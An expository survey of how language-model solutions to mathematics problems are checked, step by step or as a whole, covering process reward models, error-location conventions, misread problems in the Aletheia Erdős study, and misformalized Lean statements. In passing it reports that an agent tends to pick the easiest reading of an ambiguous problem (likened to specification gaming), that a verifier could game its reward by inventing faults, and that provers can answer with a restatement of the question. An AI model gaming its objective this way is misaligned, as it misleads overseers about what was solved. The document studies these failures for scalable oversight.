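# Solution errors visible only when reading the whole argument

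## Judging a solution by the step or as a whole

A large language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes its reasoning as a series of short steps ending in an answer. A person or a second model can then check the solution by passing or failing each step, or by reading it through and giving one verdict on the whole. The two methods should agree on an arithmetic slip, but they can disagree on whole-argument errors, which a reader can confirm only by comparing steps with each other, with the problem, or with what the solution leaves out.

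### Checking without an answer key

When the right answer is known, the easiest way to check a model's solution is to compare final answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025), a report on a model that writes proofs, gives two reasons why this is not enough. A model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and a problem that calls for a proof may have no final answer to compare. The check also can't be used on open problems, because their answers aren't known.

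Solutions with correct final answers often contain bad reasoning. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find the earliest error, if any, in 3,400 solutions by open-weight models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The percentages come from models that are now old, but the share rose with difficulty for every model in the study.

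Checking a solution step by step requires dividing it into steps, and that division depends partly on layout. A step is one unit of a written solution, usually a sentence or short paragraph that makes a claim. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their solution-writing model to start each step on a new line. Zheng and colleagues had to use solutions as written, and found that double line breaks, the usual separator, gave very uneven units. Some solutions had a break after every fragment, while others put several inferences in one long paragraph. The researchers removed all the breaks and had a language model insert new ones where a logically complete step seemed to end. The layout can therefore determine whether a mistake falls within one step or spans two.

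### Three kinds of judge

A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a solution. For theirs, Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and ended up with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For most of the collection a labeller stopped at the first negative step. The model then learned to predict the label at the point where each step ends. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, write the standard form of such a score as

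r_t = f(s_t | q, s_1, …, s_{t−1}),

where q is the problem and s_t is the step numbered t. Nothing after s_t enters the formula, so a later step cannot change the score of an earlier one, even when it shows what the earlier one was worth.

Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them instead. They have a model continue the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that this measures how likely the solution is to succeed rather than whether the step is valid, since a model can recover from an incorrect step or go wrong after a correct one.

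The prompted stepwise judge needs no special training. Zheng and colleagues gave general-purpose language models a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs, and asked for the number of the first paragraph containing an error, or −1 if there was none. Such a judge typically writes a commentary before answering, and Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* that this commentary tends to have one paragraph per step of the solution.

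A whole-solution judge reads the entire solution and gives one verdict. The oldest version in this literature is the outcome reward model, which Lightman and colleagues trained to predict whether a solution was correct, usually as determined by its final answer. Shao and colleagues built a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, summarises any issues it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal errors or critical gaps. In training, the reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the verifier's score and an expert's.

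Under that reward, a model could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. With this addition, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second model also assigned those quality scores.

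### What the judge sees and what it rules on

Descriptions of these systems tend to conflate two choices that a designer can make separately. The first is the judge's view, which is the text it is given. The isolated view contains only one step, the prefix view contains the problem and all steps so far, and the full view contains the problem and the complete solution. The second choice is the unit of the verdict, which can be the step or the solution.

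| Judge | View | Unit of verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model of Lightman and colleagues | prefix | each step |
| Prompted critic of Zheng and colleagues | full | first wrong step, or none |
| Outcome reward model of Lightman and colleagues | full | solution |
| Proof verifier of Shao and colleagues | full | solution, with a list of issues |

A "stepwise" judge gives a verdict on each step but may see more of the solution than that step. One prompt in *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a test set for process reward models, includes the instruction to "evaluate each step independently", but the judge also receives the question and the whole solution. It is doubtful that a language model can disregard the rest of a text it has just read. In a hybrid approach, Zhang, Gao and colleagues run a second scoring pass over the steps in reverse order and blend the two scores, so that later steps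 affect the score of an earlier one.

By the last step, the prefix is the complete solution, so a judge could in principle notice a clash with something near the beginning, but it still has only the latest step to judge. In the theoretical paper *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) define a verifier that answers yes if the latest step is a valid inference from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those earlier steps are correct. Their framework rests on the premise that a judge can check each step locally in this sense. As they point out, this check does not certify that the reasoning makes progress towards answering the problem, so a solution could pass at every step and still fail to answer the question.

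### The verifier in the IMO 2025 pipeline

A system built for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows that the label "step by step" can be misleading. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) uses one language model as both author and examiner. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it. It then examines the result under a different prompt and reports any faults. The author role uses this report to revise the solution, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three leading models of the time.

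Huang and Yang give the examiner model the problem and the complete solution, so it can judge each step with the whole argument in view. They instruct it to check the entire text step by step, justify its assessment of each step in a log, and open its report with a single sentence on whether the solution as a whole is valid.

It sorts faults into two classes. A critical error breaks the logical chain, as when a solution infers from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. The examiner must skip whatever depends on the error but still check independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. A justification gap occurs when the conclusion may be true but the argument for it is incomplete, as when a solution exchanges a limit and an integral without giving a reason. The examiner notes the gap, assumes the conclusion, and continues checking.

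Both classes apply to "an issue in a step", and the examiner has to quote the phrase where each issue occurs. If the solution never mentions a case, it contains no such phrase. The report format therefore seems to favour faults that occur in a specific phrase, although the prompt doesn't forbid the examiner from quoting the sentence that introduces the cases, as a sensible examiner could.

Huang and Yang accept a solution only if it passes five runs of the examiner. If each run misses a given flaw with probability 0.3, independently of the others, all five miss it about once in 400 times. If the model tends to miss that kind of flaw, the runs will often fail together and repeating them helps little. It is unclear which case applies to the pipeline. Huang and Yang report from experience that the examiner seldom misses critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it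 had missed, but they say they did not measure this. Requiring five passes can also reject correct solutions, since one that passes any single run with probability 0.9 passes five independent runs only 59% of the time. In their most compute-intensive setting, Shao and colleagues keep revising a proof until it passes all 64 checks or the budget of rounds runs out.

### From step scores to a verdict on the solution

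A judge that scores steps must still judge the whole solution, if only to choose the best of several attempts. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that every step is correct. But the product penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.97 each give 0.74, and thirty give 0.40, even though each step is equally likely to be correct.

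Taking the minimum avoids this, and treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' results. When they counted neutral steps as good and picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 attempts per problem, they got a correct answer on 78.2% of test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

Neither rule suits a model trained on estimates of a solution's chance of success, because its score at each step is already a forecast for the whole solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues find that the last step's score works better for such models. They also found that in four publicly available process reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step normally states the answer, so in those cases the minimum was largely a score for the answer.

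The third common rule is to look for the first error. Balcan and colleagues' verifier checks the prefixes in order, rejects at the first no, and accepts if there is none. If a model outputs numbers, a threshold first turns each score into a yes or no. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 200 solutions to recent competition problems with a human label on every step, likewise counts a solution as wrong if any step is wrong. Its "response-level" results come from applying this rule to a judge's step verdicts, not from asking a judge about the whole solution. A judge can therefore get credit at this level for rejecting a flawed solution because of a step that was actually correct.

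The product, the minimum and the first-error rule all give a good overall verdict to a solution whose steps all score well, so a defect that lowers no step's score doesn't affect the result. *PRISM* (2026) describes a verifier that partly fixes this. It labels each step before the last as correct, neutral or incorrect, and judges the final answer separately. If it judges the answer wrong, the overall score stays below 0.3, however clean the steps look. Otherwise, the score starts at 0.5 and rises with the quality of the steps. Because the separate judgment covers only the answer, an incomplete argument with a right answer still scores at least 0.5.

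### Measuring a judge

A judge can fail by false acceptance, passing a flawed solution or step, or by false rejection, failing a correct one. Plain accuracy hides the difference, so Pandit and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues report two rates. The positive class in both papers is the correct one, which may surprise readers used to medical tests, where a positive result means that the test found something wrong. The true positive rate (TPR) is the judge's accuracy on correct solutions, and the true negative rate (TNR) its accuracy on incorrect ones. Their harmonic mean is

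F1 = 2·TPR·TNR/(TPR+TNR).

In most of statistics the same name stands for the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a different quantity.

Suppose a judge reads 100 solutions, 60 correct and 40 flawed. It passes 54 of the correct ones and rejects 12 of the flawed ones. Its accuracy is 66%, its TPR is 54/60 = 0.9, and its TNR is only 12/40 = 0.3, which gives an F1 of 0.54/1.2 = 0.45. A judge that passed everything would have an accuracy of 60% and an F1 of zero.

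When the task is to find the first error, Zhou and colleagues count a flawed solution as handled correctly in the TNR only if the judge names the right step. If the judge in the example had blamed the wrong step in 4 of its 12 rejections, its TNR would fall to 0.2 and its F1 to about 0.33. This condition makes F1 scores from error-finding tests hard to compare with scores from pass-or-fail tests. It also requires the benchmark's makers to assign every error to a step, which is rather arbitrary for some whole-argument errors.

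### Why the unit matters for supervision

Zheng and colleagues place this work under scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose abilities approach or exceed those of their supervisors. Careful checking is slow even for experts. Labeling the solutions in *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution, including several rounds of review. The annotators for *PROCESSBENCH* hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, until the researchers gave them reference solutions, which a supervisor of work at the frontier would not have.

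A supervisor in that position may well check a few steps and trust the rest. If one step out of twenty is false, a random check of five has a one-in-four chance of including it, and spending more time to check more steps raises that chance. But if the defect lies in how the steps fit together, or in a case that none of them covers, the supervisor could check all twenty separately and find nothing wrong.

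## What makes an error visible only in the whole argument

A solution can be wrong even when each of its steps is acceptable, but that claim means little without a standard for judging a single step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) gives a fairly precise standard.

### When a step is locally valid

Sun splits a proof so that each step contains at most one new statement. A step that draws an inference is valid if three sets of statements together entail its claim, a:

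Γ, Σ, T ⊢ a.

Γ is the local context, which consists of the proof's own statements, whether written or implicit. Σ is outside knowledge, such as a theorem from a textbook. T is background theory, the arithmetic and elementary logic that authors rarely spell out. The sign ⊢ means the claim follows by the standards of careful informal mathematics, which are looser than those of a computer proof checker. Each set contains only what the step needs.

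Sun illustrates this with the usual proof that √2 is irrational. The proof supposes that √2 = a/b for integers a and b with no common factor, derives 2b² = a², and at step 7 concludes that a is even. That step needs only the local context that a² is even and a is an integer, and the outside knowledge that an integer with an even square is itself even.

A statement can serve as local context only while it is in force. Suppose a proof about an integer n first assumes that n is even and shows that n² is a multiple of 4. Once the proof moves to the case of odd n, it can no longer use the assumption or the result that depended on it. An assumption still in force at a given step is called a live assumption.

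Researchers disagree about whether a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake should count as correct. Sun requires the statements in Γ to be valid themselves, so such a step fails, and Pandit and colleagues likewise told their annotators to mark it incorrect. Balcan and colleagues' verifier takes the earlier steps as correct, so the step passes. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set of reasoning about sound recordings, a step after an error can still count as correct if it merely restates the current position, but counts as incorrect if it uses the error to reach a further conclusion. *AudioProcessBench* also defines local validity relative to a step's "immediate preceding context", a much smaller window than Sun's, so a step could pass while contradicting something ten steps back.

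### Errors that depend on the view

Very few steps contain all their own premises. For example, step 10 of the √2 proof divides both sides of an equation by 2, and a reader needs step 9 to know which equation. If every error that takes a second step to detect counted as a whole-argument error, most algebra slips would qualify. The local check should therefore include the statements a step uses along with the step itself. In a whole-argument error, each claim can follow from the statements it uses, but the solution still fails because a step uses something that is not available at that point or because the claims together do not answer the problem.

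Whether a reader can establish such a defect depends on the view. The text that would reveal it differs between the four types.

| Error | Text that reveals it | When a judge with the prefix view has that text |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a different problem | the problem as set, beside the step that departs from it | from that step on |
| Conflicting assumptions | both assumptions, and the text that opens and closes the scope of each | from the later of the two on |
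| A case left out | the full range of possibilities, and the rest of the argument up to its conclusion | when the argument concludes |
| An answer the problem rules out | the conditions in the problem, beside the final answer | at the last step |

A judge with the prefix view can notice a changed problem or conflicting assumptions part-way through. It can't establish that a case is missing until the argument ends, because a later step might still supply it. The exception is a solution that includes an explicit but false claim that its cases cover every possibility. For example, the sentence "every real number is either positive or negative" is wrong by itself, so the error is local.

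An answer that the problem rules out is a slightly unusual item on this list. It proves that the solution fails, but the cause may be of any kind, including an arithmetic slip in the middle. It belongs here because a reader can detect the failure by comparing the answer with the problem, even without finding the cause.

Other error classifications also distinguish a faulty inference from a faulty arrangement of inferences. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) separates a "logic violation", in which a single deduction breaks a rule, from "wrong division", in which the cases overlap or miss a possibility. Its "incomplete proof" class includes proving that a condition is sufficient without proving that it is necessary. *MathDebugger* (2025) counts a failure to consider all necessary cases as a logic error "even if individual computational steps appear correct".

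It is less clear how often proofs fail in these ways. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) lists four failure modes, two of which, "silent reformulation" and "local-to-global gap", sound like whole-argument errors. In an audit of eight model-written proofs, however, all eight failed instead through "premise smuggling", where the proof rests on a claim it never justifies. Such a claim sits in one step, and a judge who can see that nothing earlier supports it could flag it there. Eight proofs are too few to estimate a rate, but they are a reason not to assume that proofs usually fail through whole-argument errors.

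### Subtle falsehoods

Some errors are very hard to spot but still local. One way to tell local errors from whole-argument errors is to imagine a reader with unlimited expertise who sees only the step and the statements it uses. The error is local if she can show that the step is wrong, even if few real people could, and it is a whole-argument error if she would also need to see another part of the solution or the problem.

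Sun discusses a proof that reaches a contradiction by computing one quantity in two ways, getting ±1 the first way and 0 the second. The second computation relies on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that summarises the shape of a space. The rule states that one version of this number doubles whenever one space covers another twice. Sun points out that this is false for infinite spaces of the kind in the proof. The step is otherwise correct, since the spaces meet every condition the rule states and the conclusion follows from the rule. In Sun's terms, the entailment holds, but Σ contains a false statement.

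A specialist could reject that step without reading the rest of the proof, while a reader who doesn't know the subject could study the whole proof and still accept it. A model judge that assessed whole proofs missed two flawed ones, and Sun attributes both misses to unfamiliar false mathematics in a rigorous-looking form.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, tested model judges on proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. For the two judges they examined closely, nearly 90% of the flawed proofs that each wrongly accepted had errors of reasoning or structure. They take this to suggest that judges struggle where an argument needs "global scrutiny". But their reasoning category includes false mathematical claims and computational mistakes, which usually occur in one step, so an error that a judge missed wasn't necessarily global.

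### Accumulated doubt

A reader can also doubt a long solution without suspecting any particular defect, because small doubts about single steps compound, as in the product of step scores. If a solution has 30 independent steps, each 98% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is about 55%. A reader could reasonably accept any one step and still be nearly undecided about the whole solution.

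This doubt about the whole argument comes from possible errors in individual steps. If one of the 30 steps is wrong, a closer look at that step could show it, so the right remedy is to check the steps more carefully. Raising the chance that each step is correct to 99.8% raises the chance that all 30 are correct to about 94%.

The same remedy does nothing for a whole-argument error. The probability that a solution is correct is

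P(every step is valid) × P(no whole-argument error, given that every step is valid).

Checking steps increases only the first factor. If, hypothetically, one in ten solutions with valid steps left out a case, a reader who was certain of every step should still be at most 90% confident in the solution.

The figure of 0.55 assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful for a single author. A model that misread a definition may go wrong at every step that uses it. When mistakes cluster like this, the chance of a solution with no wrong steps is usually higher, up to 0.98 if the steps are all right or all wrong together. The chance is at least 1 − 30 × 0.02 = 0.40, however the mistakes are distributed.

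### The argument that every error is local

There is a serious five-premise objection to the idea of an error that belongs to no step.

1. A solution is a finite list of steps, each of which either introduces an assumption or infers a claim.
2. A judge can check each inferred claim against everything the step may use, including all live assumptions and no expired ones.
3. If every inference passes, then each claim follows from the assumptions live at its step. This holds for the earliest inference and carries over from each step to the next.
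4. The judge can check the last step against the problem. Its claim must be what the problem asks for, and it must depend on no assumption beyond what the problem gives.
5. A solution that passes all these checks is correct.

It follows that a wrong solution fails at some step, so its error belongs to that step and no error is irreducibly global.

The argument seems right, and it covers all four types of error. A solution to a different problem fails at the last step, where its claim isn't the one the problem asked for. A solution that carries an assumption outside the case where it applied fails at the step that uses it. A solution that misses a case fails where it concludes that the result holds in general, because the cases it treated don't establish that. An answer that violates a condition of the problem fails, at the latest, when the judge compares the answer with the condition.

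But to apply the checks in this argument, a judge needs a list of every assumption in force, including implicit ones, and a record of where each stops applying. At the last step it also needs the problem and a way to tell which assumptions the solution never discharged. A judge with all of this has in effect followed the whole solution. The argument therefore describes what a perfect stepwise judge would need to see. It doesn't show that someone could find the error by reading the faulty step alone, or even with a few of the steps around it.

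*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) presents a method that comes close to supplying what such a judge needs. It rewrites a proof as blocks, each of which states its premises, conclusion, proof and the other blocks it depends on. To check a block, a model gathers all the premises the block inherits and tests whether the block's proof establishes its conclusion from them. If the block uses another block's conclusion, the model also tests whether the block has first proved the other block's premises. When the blocks are short and have few dependencies, the amount of text in one check doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

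This is good evidence that local checking can catch many errors, but much depends on how the proof is rewritten. If the original proof never claims that its cases are exhaustive, whoever rewrites it has to notice that the proof needs this claim and add it, which requires considering the argument as a whole.

Sun's own system runs into a related difficulty. A language model elaborates each step, listing its local context and outside knowledge, and the system accepts a proof only when it has verified every step. The instructions require every original sentence with mathematical content to appear word for word in at least one step. An unwritten coverage claim has no sentence to copy, so the model must add it as implicit context. This is hard to get right even when the proof has no error. The system failed to verify one valid proof because the model would not assume that a certain group was linear,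 which specialists in the area take for granted.

Many judges get less help than this. The process reward models in the previous section score a step from the raw text before it, with no list of what is still in force. A judge that sees only an isolated step has even less to go on, and can both miss real errors and report false ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which judging units out of context produced spurious failures. The paper's own system splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and searches each part for errors, but it gives the model the complete problem and solution every time. A second check, also with the full text, decides whether each reported error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

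### Where annotators put the error

The written rules for labelling errors by step show how far the location of a whole-argument error is a matter of convention.

Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators an explicit rule for missing cases. If the main proof omits a case, the annotator marks the last step, because there is "no concrete step to mark as incorrect". If the proof of an intermediate result omits a case, the annotator marks the step that states that result and every later step that depends on it. Their example is a proof about all real numbers that treats positive and negative numbers separately but considers only integers in the positive case. The annotator marks the conclusion of the positive case. As written, the example also omits zero, so by the same rules the last step would be incorrect too.

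The rule makes sense because a judge with the prefix view can't know that the case is missing until the conclusion. The rule also puts the negative label on a sentence that could appear word for word in a complete proof.

Other rules locate the error from the same omission at a different step. Suppose step 3 of a twelve-step proof introduces two cases when there are three, steps 4 to 11 treat those two, and step 12 draws the conclusion. Pandit and colleagues' rule marks step 12. In *STEPS* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, a language model locates errors and is told to "select the segment immediately before the gap", which here is probably step 11. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) marks the earliest step that asserts something false about the problem, the subject matter or the solution's own earlier reasoning. That would be step 3 if it states there are only two cases.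 If no step states this and the conclusion happens to be true, there may be nothing to mark. Annotators in that study could record even a wrong answer as having no clearly locatable error.

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for some of this ambiguity by counting a prediction as correct if it falls within one step of the human label, on the grounds that many errors can reasonably belong to several consecutive steps. In the twelve-step proof, that tolerance would cover the difference between steps 11 and 12, but a judge who blamed step 3, where the solution set out its incomplete list of cases, would still be wrong by nine steps.

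Kong and colleagues depart from first-error labelling for a different reason. They observe that model-written proofs often contain a minor slip before the error that invalidates the overall reasoning, and that an annotator who stops at the slip may never record the later error. Their annotators therefore read the entire proof and record the first fatal error, such as proving only one direction of an equivalence, separately from any recoverable errors before it, such as a slip in notation.

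One of their examples tries to prove that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. At step 5, the proof mixes up two sign conventions. At step 9, it concludes that the circle is the minimum because it is the only curve that meets a necessary condition for a minimum, but the proof never shows that a minimum exists. The annotators recorded step 5 as recoverable and step 9 as fatal. On a benchmark scored by the first error, the correct answer would be step 5, and a judge that ignored the sign error and identified the missing existence proof would get no credit.

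Under Kong and colleagues' scoring, a judge's criticism matches the expert's only if both the step and the reason agree. A judge that rejects a flawed proof but misses the first fatal error gets half credit. Average accuracy on flawed proofs across eleven model configurations was 12.3 points lower under this stricter scheme than when only the verdict was scored. The researchers don't report how much of the drop came from bad reasons and how much from sound reasons at a different step.

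*Hard2Verify* contains 158 flawed solutions. GPT-5, the strongest judge tested, marked at least one step wrong in 148 of them, but its first marked step matched the annotators' in only 107. So in 41 solutions, about a quarter of the flawed ones, its overall verdict was right but its first marked step differed from theirs. Some of these are surely mistakes, where GPT-5 marked a sound step wrong or missed an earlier error. Others may be omissions that it detected but marked at a different step, since the prompts that Pandit and colleagues print do not include the rule about missing cases. The published results don't show how many of the 41 are of each kind.

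A report that could list two locations would avoid some of these forced choices. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system of many cooperating models for research mathematics, includes a reviewer that reads the problem and the finished proof as a single argument. When one section depends on another that doesn't support it, the reviewer identifies both sections.

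## Solving a different problem from the one set

A solution can be sound from beginning to end and still prove a different claim from the one the problem asked for. The difference is harmless if the requested claim follows immediately from the proved one. For example, a proof that a sum is at least 12 also shows that it is at least 10. The solution fails if its result leaves the requested claim unproved.

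A solution can address the wrong problem by dropping a condition or by working out the wrong quantity, such as the length of a rectangle's side when the problem asks for its area. It can also prove something weaker than what was intended, or even something vacuous, which holds for reasons unrelated to the problem's difficulty. Another error is to use a technical term in a sense that is valid elsewhere. Some mathematicians count zero as a natural number and others don't, so "the smallest natural number such that..." can have two correct answers, depending on the convention.

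Dropping a condition can make a problem easier or harder. Finding a number with property A is easier than finding one with both A and B. But proving that every number has property A is harder than proving it only for numbers with property B, and a correct proof of the harder claim still answers the original question. In a proof of this kind, the danger is assuming an extra condition, which narrows the claim.

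### A rectangle with one word dropped

A rectangle has a perimeter of 20, and its length and width are different integers. What is the largest area it can have? Here is a solution in six steps.

1. We need the largest area of a rectangle with integer sides and perimeter 20.
2. If the sides are a and b, then 2a + 2b = 20, so b = 10 − a.
3. The area is a(10 − a) = 25 − (a − 5)².
4. Since (a − 5)² is never negative, the area is at most 25.
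5. The sides a = b = 5 are integers, and they give a perimeter of 20 and an area of 25.
6. The largest area is therefore 25.

This correctly proves that 25 is the answer to the question in step 1. But the problem rules out the square, so a ≠ 5. Then (a − 5)² is at least 1, so the area is at most 24, and a 6 by 4 rectangle has that area.

A judge with the isolated view cannot find the error, because step 1 is an ordinary problem statement, the algebra in step 3 is correct, and the claims about the sides in step 5 are all true.

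A judge with the prefix view has the problem from the start, so it could notice at step 1 that the restatement omits a condition. But a restatement infers nothing, so a judge looking for faulty inferences may accept it and then check the later steps against step 1 instead of the problem. It could still catch the omission at step 5, where a = b contradicts the problem's word "different", but only if it compares that step with the original wording.

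The last prefix is the complete solution, so any advantage of the full view comes from the question that usually goes with it. Deciding whether a solution answers a problem gives a reader a reason to compare the two, while checking whether step 5 follows from step 2 does not.

Comparing final answers would catch this solution but not every solution with the same fault. If the perimeter were 22, two adjacent sides would add up to 11 and the largest area would be 5 × 6 = 30. That rectangle already has different sides, so a solver who forgot the condition would still get the right answer.

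### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The most informative measurement of misreading comes from open research problems. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, which runs on the Gemini Deep Think model, has three components that write, verify and revise solutions. They repeat these steps until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked as open in Thomas Bloom's online database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

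The verifier passed 212 responses. A team of mathematicians, most of them working outside their own specialities, narrowed these to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely.

| Grade | Responses | Share of the 200 graded definitively |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a question other than the intended one | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
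| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 | not included |

So 63 responses were technically correct, but 50 of them (79%) proved something other than what Erdős had meant to ask. Many of these, though not all, were trivial under Aletheia's reading. There may have been more than 50 misreadings, because a response that misread the problem and then made a serious mathematical mistake would be among the 137.

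Aletheia's errors were partly due to how the problems were stated. In a few cases a transcription error or an omission, on the website or in Erdős's own writings, had made the question too easy. More often, a term or notation had several accepted meanings. Bloom's site sets out which meanings it uses, but the researchers had not given Aletheia those conventions. One of their examples is convolution, a way of combining two sequences of numbers. Additive convolution combines the terms whose positions add up to n, and Dirichlet convolution combines those whose positions multiply to n, so a flawless proof about one can fail to answer a question about the other.

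The 79% figure is also not the rate at which Aletheia misreads problems. Even fairly rare misreadings can account for most of the correct-looking solutions when the real problems are hard enough. These problems were open, so Aletheia usually had little chance of solving one it read correctly, but a good chance if it misread the problem as something easy. Suppose, for illustration, that it misread one problem in ten and could solve 70% of the misread versions but only 2% of the others. Out of 700 problems, it would solve 49 misread versions and about 13 of the problems it read correctly, which is close to the study's result.

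In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a companion report on the same agent, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) write that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even when an expert would see that it was obviously unintended. They compare this to specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose. They may well be right, but the Erdős counts can't establish it. Even if the agent chose readings at random, its accepted solutions would mostly address easy ones, because those are the ones it could solve. They add that the base model in the Erdős study was substantially weaker than the one that followed in January 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

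Erdős-75 (numbered as in Bloom's database) differs because the error was in the source of the problem. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem as the website stated it, and the website had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated his own question in that paper. A judge with the full view could have compared every line of the solution with every word of the problem and found no discrepancy, because the evidence of the mistake was in neither text.

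In the final stage, the researchers checked whether each solution addressed the intended problem and whether it was already in the literature. They describe this stage as the longest and most arduous part of the project. Before it, their count of meaningfully correct solutions was substantially higher than 13.

### Formal proof as the limiting case

Even perfect stepwise checking would miss a misread problem, and formal proof comes close to demonstrating this. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, the one most AI systems use, a small core program called the kernel checks every inference, tracks which assumptions are in force, and rejects a proof by cases that omits a case. Apart from bugs in the kernel, this excludes invalid steps, expired assumptions and missing cases. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its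 author intended. If someone entered the rectangle problem without the condition a ≠ b, Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 25.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. It uses the term "misformalization" for a formal statement that fails to capture the intended mathematics, and sorts misformalizations into three levels by where the fault arose. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far.

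| Level | Original wording | Cases fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | accurate and explicit | 252 |
| Underspecified | accurate, but leaves something unsaid | 23 |
| Source | not what was intended | 16 |

One translation error concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are zero. The formal definition required all of these coefficients to be odd. Since zero is even, no polynomial qualified, and any claim about "all such polynomials" would have been vacuously true.

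The mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems includes an underspecified question about two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. Must some sum of a member of one set and a member of the other be composite? Green meant the question for large N but left that implicit, and the formal version covered every N from 1 up. When N = 1, both sets must be {1}, and their only sum is 2, which is prime. The formal statement was therefore false for a reason irrelevant to Green's question.

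The published wording of Erdős-728 left out restrictions without which the question is trivial, so even a perfect translation of it would have produced the wrong problem.

These defects don't all help a solver. In an audit of 100 statements drawn at random from the non-open part of the collection, *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and only three weakened the intended claim. Yet when people inspect the proofs and disproofs that automated systems produce across the whole collection, they mainly find misformalizations. This looks like the same selection effect as in the Erdős study. Defective statements are a minority, but a defect often makes a statement easy to prove or refute, so they are over-represented among the statements that machines settle.

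*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect from running a simple proving system on 236 targets listed as open. The system settled eight and also exposed several misformalizations by producing short disproofs. One was a version of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that share certain properties with a sphere. The formal version omitted the condition that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Topologists normally assume this condition, and without it some spaces refute the statement. Another defect was in Erdős-507, a question about the smallest triangle formed by three distinct points. The formal version allowed the same point to serve as two corners, which gives a triangle of area zero.

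Some statements in the collection require the solver to supply a value as well as a proof. Moalla and colleagues found that the value can restate the question. For example, a system asked for the largest n with some property can answer "the largest n with that property", and the proof that the two are equal is then immediate. They did not count such results as solutions. The kernel can confirm that an answer satisfies the statement but can't check whether it is informative.

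Formalization forces people to write down conditions that ordinary mathematical prose leaves out. Erdős-978 was originally the question of whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that no (k−2)th power of a prime divides. Repeated attempts to formalize it showed that it needed further hypotheses. One is that no such prime power divides every value of f, since otherwise the answer is trivially no. The informal problem now uses the corrected wording too. People who knew what the problem was for had to make this correction, because the kernel doesn't do that work.

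### Whether reading the whole solution helps

Aletheia's verifier approved all 50 of the correct answers to unintended questions, which is evidence against relying on a whole-solution judge to catch misreadings, even though such a judge has both the problem and the final claim. But the verifier didn't have the site's conventions either, so a judge explicitly instructed to work out the problem for itself would be a more demanding test.

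One example comes from FirstProof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians released in February 2026 to test AI systems. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the Aletheia agent on different Gemini models. Problem 5 involved the "slice filtration", a term from topology, and one version interpreted it in what the researchers call an archaic sense. The expert reviewers classed that solution as a misinterpretation and did not check its mathematics, so it is unknown whether the proof works even in the older sense.

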